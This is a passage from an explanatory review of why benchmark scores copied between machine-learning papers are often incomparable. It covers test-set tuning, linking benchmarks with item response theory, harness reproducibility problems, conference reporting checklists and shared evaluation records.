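| Classifier B | 76% | 64% |

A scores 10 to 12 points higher than B on both tests. But if one paper reported A's score on the harder test and another reported B's score on the easier one, both scores would be 76%. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation for their results, and it doesn't account for classifiers that are good at different kinds of image.

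In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) tested both a consistent and an inconsistent change of conditions. Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings on the test set. They measured how much harm this does on two image tasks and three language tasks, with eight models for each task, training 36,000 networks in all. In each of 30 runs per model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy.

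Tuning on the test set raised the average accuracy of every model, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. When all the models had this advantage, the rankings barely moved. One neighbouring pair swapped places on each of two tasks, and the top model stayed the same on all five. When only one model had the advantage, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. Three models on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, show the difference. All the figures are accuracy on the test set:

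| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 |

The models rank in the same order whether all of them are tuned on validation data or all on test data. But if BERT had been tuned on the test data and compared with scores copied from rivals tuned on validation data, it would have scored 69.60 against their 68.53 and 68.35, and moved from third place to first.

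This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who must compare a new method with published results tuned on the test set. They can tune their own method the same way, say so, and expect a fairly sound ranking, though both scores will be too high. But Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random combinations per run. A search that learns from earlier attempts, or months of manual tuning, could fit the test data more closely and affect some methods more than others.

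### Gaps too large for the conditions to explain

The gap between two reported scores combines the effect of the method with the effect of the different conditions, so a reader who can bound the second effect can also bound the first. If a new score is 3 points higher and the conditions could have moved it by up to 10 points either way, the method contributed somewhere between −7 and +13 points, and the comparison doesn't show whether it helped. If the gap is 30 points and the same limit applies, the method contributed at least 20.

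Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, is an extreme case. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is 66 points higher. Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured a fall of 38 points in recognizing emotions from speech, one of the largest effects of changed conditions in this literature. Subtracting even that much would leave a gain of 28 points.

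It is harder to say how much of the 66 points comes from the model itself. The 2025 models answered without tools such as web search, and tools help some models much more than others. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's own tests, reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by the same 8 points, it would score about 66% without them, but that is a guess based on a different model.

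A fairer comparison sets Mythos Preview's 56.8% beside the original 8%, since neither model had tools. The gain is still 49 points. Some of that may also come from the conditions:

- Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which pushed the first scores down. A different model of equal ability would have failed on partly different questions and probably scored a little higher.
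- The questions have been public since 2025, so later models may have seen some of them in training. For the runs with tools, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had another model look for retrieved answers, but this doesn't remove anything learned earlier.
- Testers may treat refusals differently. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in an independent test and scored 53%. The choice between counting refusals as failures and passing them to another model could therefore move a score by several points.

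None of these could plausibly account for 49 points, so models have clearly improved at answering such questions. The data don't support a precise figure for the improvement, much less a ranking of two current models whose scores are a few points apart.

A smaller gap can be convincing if the conditions are known to put the new method at a disadvantage. Suppose a new image classifier scores 80% on Recht and colleagues' harder ImageNet test, and an old paper gives ResNet-152 a score of 78.3% on the original one. The lead is only 1.7 points, but ResNet-152 and similar models lost more than 10 points on the harder test, so the new classifier's true lead is almost certainly larger. This argument needs evidence that the new conditions lower scores, beyond the researchers' impression that their own test is harder.

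### Linking two tests through shared models

If some models have taken both tests, their results show how much harder one test is than the other. Designers of school and university exams have used this idea for decades, through a set of methods called item response theory. In its simplest form, each test taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is

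$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. A common extension gives each question another number, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Item Response Scaling Laws*).

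Estimating models' ability and questions' difficulty together is better than counting failures because it accounts for which models tried each question. A question that only weak models have tried may have a high failure rate without being hard.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. For a model m and a benchmark b, they assume that

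$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores at once.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for two benchmarks. In this invented example, models P and Q took both, while A took only benchmark X and B took only benchmark Y:

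| Model | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| A | 82% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 73% |

The two copied scores put A 9 points ahead of B. The first step in linking the benchmarks is to convert each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the logistic function. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so X can be given a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capabilities then equal the log-odds on X, which are about 1.0 for P, 2.0 for Q and 1.5 for A.

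On Y, the log-odds are about −2 for P and 0 for Q. From P to Q, capability rises by 1 and the log-odds rise by 2, so Y's slope is 2. Q scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals Q's capability, 2.0. B's score of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, and solving 2 × (C − 2) = 1 for B's capability, C, gives 2.5.

B is therefore one unit ahead of A. The formula predicts that B would score 92% on X, compared with A's 82%, and that A would score 27% on Y, compared with B's 73%. The copied scores put the models in the wrong order because Y is much harder than X.

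This conclusion depends on whether P and Q were tested on Y under the same conditions as B. Suppose P and Q had better tools than B on Y, and so scored 50% and 88%. Y's estimated difficulty would then fall to 1.0, and B's 73% would give it a capability of only 1.5, the same as A's. Linking corrects for the difficulty of a benchmark, but not for differences in how people ran it.

### Results from 38 benchmarks

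Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which range from common-sense questions to research mathematics. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

A single benchmark couldn't cover this range, because very weak models all score about zero on a hard test and very strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test, which hides real differences between them. Linking the benchmarks let Ho and colleagues follow the best models over several years. They estimate that the leading capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

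The scale has some independent support. Another research group had estimated how long a person would take to do the software tasks that each model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of that time on 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, among the 18 with enough models in common.

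The scale is better at comparing models released years apart than at separating close rivals. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other. Epoch AI had run a few of the benchmarks itself, but the other results came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

Reducing each model to one number also hides its strengths. The formula overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension that distinguishes models strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

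Two further problems come from the data. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's total score, because results on single questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie near zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are.

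### When questions of different difficulty change the ranking

A single difficulty value for each benchmark also doesn't capture its mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose A solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, while B solves 80% and 50%. A wins by 78% to 74% on a benchmark with 80% easy questions, but B wins by 65% to 60% on one with equal numbers of each.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out when such a reversal is possible. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution along it. They then measure the average distance that the questions would have to move to match the distribution that the user cares about, and call this W. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

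$$\big|\,\text{gap on the benchmark} - \text{gap on the user's distribution}\,\big| \le L \times W$$

For MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, W is 0.164 when the user wants an even spread of difficulty. If L is 0.5, the two gaps can differ by at most 0.082, or 8.2 points. A model that leads by 10 points on MATH-500 would therefore also lead on the even spread, but a model that leads by 5 points might not. Users usually don't know L, because it depends on how both models perform at every level of difficulty.

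Ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues analysed had a distance (W) of at least 0.10 from an even spread of question difficulty. An uneven spread is a fault only if it doesn't suit the benchmark's purpose. A benchmark for advanced students, for example, should contain mostly hard questions. Some benchmarks also have no questions in parts of the difficulty scale. On AIME'24, which has 30 problems, the five widest gaps cover half of the scale, and a model could improve within one of them without gaining a point.

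Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with the simplest form of item response theory, in which the more able of two models is more likely to solve each question. If that were exactly true, no change in the mix of questions could reverse a ranking. The reversals they warn about can therefore happen only to the extent that real models depart from the formula used to estimate difficulty.

Their difficulty scale also can't be used to compare difficulty across benchmarks, because they rescaled it separately for each one. The hardest question in a benchmark is always rated near 1, whether it comes from a school test or an olympiad.

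### When nothing connects the results

Two sets of results cannot be linked if they share no models or questions. Without P and Q in the invented example, and with a slope of 1, the scores show only that A's capability is 1.5 above the difficulty of X (82%) and B's is 1.0 above the difficulty of Y (73%). A is better if Y is as hard as X, but B is better if Y is one unit harder. Adding the same amount to both B's capability and the difficulty of Y leaves every predicted score unchanged, so no number of further results from Y alone can show which model is better.

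A program may still produce a ranking when two groups of results are unconnected. Ho and colleagues' procedure starts all capabilities and difficulties at zero and includes a small penalty for large values, which helps keep the estimates stable. With unconnected groups, that penalty would determine how far apart the groups were, and a reader who saw only the final ranking wouldn't know.

Even well-known language models have few benchmarks in common. The 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with three scores or fewer. They also left out agents built for one benchmark, partly because such agents are rarely tested on others. Many methods in ordinary research papers are also built for one benchmark. A paper on recognising emotions in Korean speech and another on Italian speech may have no system in common, and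 a model that accepts only audio can't be tested on silent video.

Researchers can sometimes compare methods A and B from different papers through a shared baseline, such as a standard network trained in both. If A beat the baseline on one dataset and B lost to it on the other, A is probably better, provided that rankings are stable between those datasets. If both beat it, the comparison doesn't show which is better unless the two margins are very different. The baseline may also differ between the papers. The scores that Pineda and colleagues collected for one plain network differed by more than 3 points between papers, so differences in the baseline alone could introduce an error of that size.

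Translation can make a question easier or harder, so the original and translated versions can't automatically be treated as a question the two tests share. A model that handles both languages could connect the tests, but only if its ability is the same in both languages, which is often what the researchers want to find out. Truong and colleagues claim that an ability estimate carries over only between benchmarks that measure the same thing.

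If an old model still runs, researchers can test it on a small part of the new benchmark. This would give a direct, if rough, measurement of the old model's score on that benchmark, which is missing when they only copy its earlier result. A small number of questions may be enough. Truong and colleagues found that 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were enough to estimate how a new model's performance grows with training, once enough other models had answered the benchmark's questions to establish how difficult they were.

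## How have conferences, leaderboards and research groups changed their practice?

The shared task is one of the oldest remedies for incomparable scores. The organisers give every team the same test items, keep the answers secret and score all the entries themselves, so no team can choose an easier split or a more generous version of the metric. TREC and WMT work this way, as does the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, which has run shared tasks since 2008 and invited proposals for new ones in its call for FIRE (2026). Organisers who propose a competition for NeurIPS (2026) should explain how they will deal with possible leakage.

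The search-engine audit by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that shared tasks produce good baselines, since later papers rarely beat TREC's best systems. But once organisers release a collection with its answers, later researchers can choose weaker baselines. Shared tasks also don't equalise resources. In the kitchen-video competition, one of the two teams that tied for third place had private pretraining data.

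### Common harnesses

For language models, much of the standardisation has come through widely used evaluation software, such as Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. A tester who uses one of these harnesses doesn't have to write prompts and scoring code for each benchmark, which removes many accidental differences between testers. Differences between harnesses remain, as LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores showed.

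Even two runs of the same harness can produce different scores. Batzner and colleagues followed HELM's recipes for three small models on 14 benchmarks and compared the score for each question with the one HELM had published. The scores mostly agreed, but there were exceptions.

In one benchmark, models judge whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings from a larger table, using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Runs with the older and newer versions had the same 1,000 identifiers, but each identifier referred to a different question in the two runs.

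Pythia's zero scores came from answers that HELM recorded as empty. HELM had sent those questions to Together.ai, a company that hosts models, and every answer came back starting with a line break. The recipe treats a line break as the end of an answer, so HELM discarded the text that followed.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. That need not indicate a fault, because the recipe has the model choose its words at random. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right in any one run, two runs give the same score with probability

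$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For p = 0.04, this is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. The two runs weren't quite the same test, though, because the published records kept one answer per question and the new run kept five.

Some smaller disagreements, mostly for Pythia, remained unexplained. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software that served the model caused them, but the records aren't detailed enough to confirm this. To repeat a test, other researchers therefore need to know the software versions and the provider as well as the harness.

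### Reporting checklists

Checklists address missing information. NeurIPS introduced one on reproducibility in 2019 and now requires a broader version with every paper. REFORMS, published in 2024, is a similar checklist for scientists in other fields who use machine learning.

NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason. Under the instructions for NeurIPS (2026), for example, they may explain that error bars would have taken too much computing. However, authors must also state whether their main claims match their results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise, and answering "no" to that question will count against them.

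ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has a checklist based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. Several of its questions match faults described earlier. Authors must say:

- how many examples they used and how they split them, even for well-known datasets;
- whether a score comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs;
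- which implementation and settings of a metric they used;
- how they searched for the model's settings, and on which data.

Like NeurIPS, ACL conferences don't treat a justified "no" on the checklist as grounds for rejection, but they can reject a paper for misleading answers. Readers can now check the answers because ACL conferences publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review announced this change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

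A completed checklist doesn't make two studies comparable. Suppose one paper tests emotion recognition on speakers who also appear in the training data, and another tests it on unseen speakers. Both papers can describe their splits fully and have a "yes" for every checklist question. A careful reader will know not to compare the scores, which is useful, but still won't know what the first method would have scored on unseen speakers.

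There is also little evidence that checklists have improved the comparisons. Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* examined ten highly cited papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Seven had public code, but none reported the uncertainty of its results or a significance test. More recent surveys of multimodal and medical-imaging papers also found error bars or significance tests in only a minority. These surveys cover different fields and count different things, so they don't establish a trend. AUG, the fusion method whose creators used the test set to choose their final model, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, years after the conference made its checklist compulsory.

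Some researchers think the statistical questions have gone too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how NeurIPS expanded its single 2021 question about error bars. Recht, who led the ImageNet replication, considers the original question reasonable, because it is worth knowing whether a result varies wildly between runs. The 2023 version added "other information about the statistical significance", which Recht calls "statistics creep". The objection has some force, because an error bar from five random seeds can look rigorous but doesn't reveal a badly tuned baseline, which may matter far more.

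### What reviewers may demand in 2026

The main conferences differ in how specific their rules are:

| | Baselines | Error bars | Claims to beat the state of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | New methods for a particular application should face the non-machine-learning approaches in common use, as well as ordinary baselines | Authors report them or justify leaving them out | Claims must match the results |
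| ICML | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| ACL conferences | Poorly tuned baselines count as a flaw | "Ideally" for the main results | A record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution |

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, uses a form on which reviewers judge in general terms whether the experiments are well designed and the evidence supports the claims (ICML, 2026). Reviewers can object to a copied score on those grounds, but they have to notice the problem without being prompted. ICML encourages but does not require authors to submit code, and considers whether code is available when choosing papers (ICML, 2026).

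The ACL rules are the most detailed. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers against rejecting a paper because it doesn't beat the state of the art, particularly if the authors never said it did. Reviewers also shouldn't ask for extra experiments, or for comparisons with closed commercial models, which may have seen the test data, unless the paper's claim depends on them. They can still demand a re-run baseline when authors claim that their method is better than an older one, because that claim depends on a fair comparison between the two.

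Another rule lets reviewers reject the argument that a bad practice is acceptable because earlier papers followed it. For example, earlier use of a faulty split of CREMA-D wouldn't be enough to justify using it in a new paper on fusion. Reviewers also shouldn't treat work on a language other than English as less general than work on English alone.

The rules about earlier work are looser. Authors must take account of closely related work published at least three months before the deadline, but reviewers can't penalize them for omitting a preprint. This is fair to authors in a fast-moving field, but it means a method can pass review as "state of the art" when a better result is already public.

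Conferences have tried to accommodate papers that don't report state-of-the-art results. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, a study that gives new insight by evaluating existing methods counts as original, and theory papers needn't outperform anything. Negative results have their own category, but they must be surprising and come with an analysis of their causes, so a plain report that a published method failed to beat its baseline might not qualify.

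Such a report has a better chance in a separate track of the conference. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets". In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) welcomes reproductions and audits of earlier evaluations, and studies of how different test designs lead to different conclusions. In a blog post explaining the change (NeurIPS, 2026), the track chairs write that disagreements in the field often come from how researchers design and report their tests, and that a submission need not "beat a baseline".

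Authors who introduce a dataset in this track must explain which claims it can support and under what assumptions. They must also describe it in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Anyone who submits a benchmark suite or testing tool must supply working code. These requirements should make later re-runs easier. The track is too new in this form for anyone to know whether it has changed what researchers do elsewhere.

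### From leaderboards to shared records

For years, Papers with Code was the best-known place to look up state-of-the-art results. The website, owned by Meta, listed published scores by task and dataset. Many of the scores were copied from papers, so a single ranking could mix results obtained with different data splits, inputs and tuning budgets. The site closed in July 2025.

*Every Eval Ever*, the repository that Batzner and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps each score together with the conditions that produced it. One record describes one test run in a fixed layout:

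| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score came from a new run or a document |
| Model | Its name, and whether the tester used a company's servers or a local copy |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit and similar choices |
| Results | Each score, its metric, whether higher is better, and any margin of error |
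| Single items (optional) | The prompt, answer and score for every question |

Programs convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this layout, and volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. Contributors can leave most fields empty, because stricter rules would have excluded most existing results. The repository shows which fields are empty.

It also keeps contradictory results. Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, each labelled with its harness, and the maintainers don't rule on which is correct. Nobody can edit a record after it is added. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a withdrawn result stays visible with a note, so that researchers can still repeat earlier analyses.

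By May 2026 the repository held over 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 reporting formats. The number of models is probably too high, because a list of the most-tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, as well as "Human".

In 98% of the rows, the platform that ran the model is unknown or missing. That figure depends heavily on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, which supplied 71% of the rows. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the platform is present in 27% of rows, and temperature and output limit in 23%. Some of the gaps aren't reporting failures, because the platform field applies only to models reached through a remote service. But readers usually can't find out whether two scores were produced at the same temperature.

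Perplexity shows why the label on a score matters. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that measure it on the same text. Both start from the same total loss, but one divides by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Suppose a team compresses Llama-2-7B with no damage at all, measures 8.79 per word, and compares this with a copied 5.47. The compressed model will look much worse. The two figures are related by

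$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \left(\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right)^{N_{\text{tokens}}/N_{\text{words}}}$$

The exponent is about 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and about 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. A reader who knows the number of tokens and words can convert one figure into the other exactly. This is a rare case in which better records are enough to fix a comparison without rerunning anything.

Records that name the scaffold help in a similar way with agents, because a leaderboard that listed only the models would not show the scaffold's effect on scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, switching from the scaffold CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%.

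However, the repository can't make unconnected tests comparable. Batzner and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of questions in three benchmarks, but they fitted each benchmark separately, without shared models to link the scales. The three sets of difficulties therefore can't be compared directly, although they concluded that the questions in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were generally harder than those in the other two.

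Batzner and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, but current tools and reports are not standardised enough to support them. Whether the repository can help depends on who contributes, and companies may still withhold the settings behind their own scores. Its coverage is also weaker for multimodal tests than for text.

### Why authors still chase records

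Strong incentives work against these reforms. Trosten calls beating every competitor on the standard benchmarks "a golden ticket to publication". In *Reviewing Advice* (2021), the organisers of that year's ACL conference complained that some reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. The current ACL guidelines still list this among common reviewing mistakes, which suggests that reviewers still do it. Authors can now report such reviews to the chairs.

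Reviewers have little time to check comparisons carefully. They can see which number in a table is highest in a few seconds, but may need hours to find out whether the numbers came from the same split. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and says that submissions are growing far faster than the number of reviewers. It calls this a crisis, and a new reviewing policy applies to submissions from October 2026. More detailed rules about baselines won't help much if reviewers don't have time to apply them.

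Authors who want to re-run their baselines may also lack the money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the language-model tests in their repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the model's price and whether a second model grades the answers. Their middle estimate is about $220,000, or roughly one dollar for each model on each benchmark, so cost is a weak reason to copy a single score rather than re-run the test.

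But the estimate assumes 1,000 short questions with answers of only 20 tokens. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per question, at the middle estimate's price of $15 per million tokens, one test would cost $75 and the whole repository about $17 million. Methods that need training cost even more, because a fair comparison includes the search for good settings. Trosten accepts that most researchers lack the resources for repeated runs, and argues that institutions, companies and publishers must share the burden.

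Trosten argues that laboratories don't all take the same shortcuts. They differ in how many runs they try before reporting one, and in what they consider acceptable, so copying scores puts the most scrupulous group at a disadvantage.

### How much common benchmarks have helped

Comparisons were no better before public benchmarks, when research groups often tested on data that nobody else had and a reader who doubted a result could do little to check it. Shared datasets let researchers re-run experiments. The audits of metric learning, fusion and medical segmentation were possible only because the datasets were public, and the ImageNet rankings held up on new images even though the scores fell.

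The same is true of shared software. Batzner and colleagues could trace Pythia's zero scores to a line break because HELM had published the model's answers to individual questions. If HELM had published only an average, readers would probably have blamed the model.
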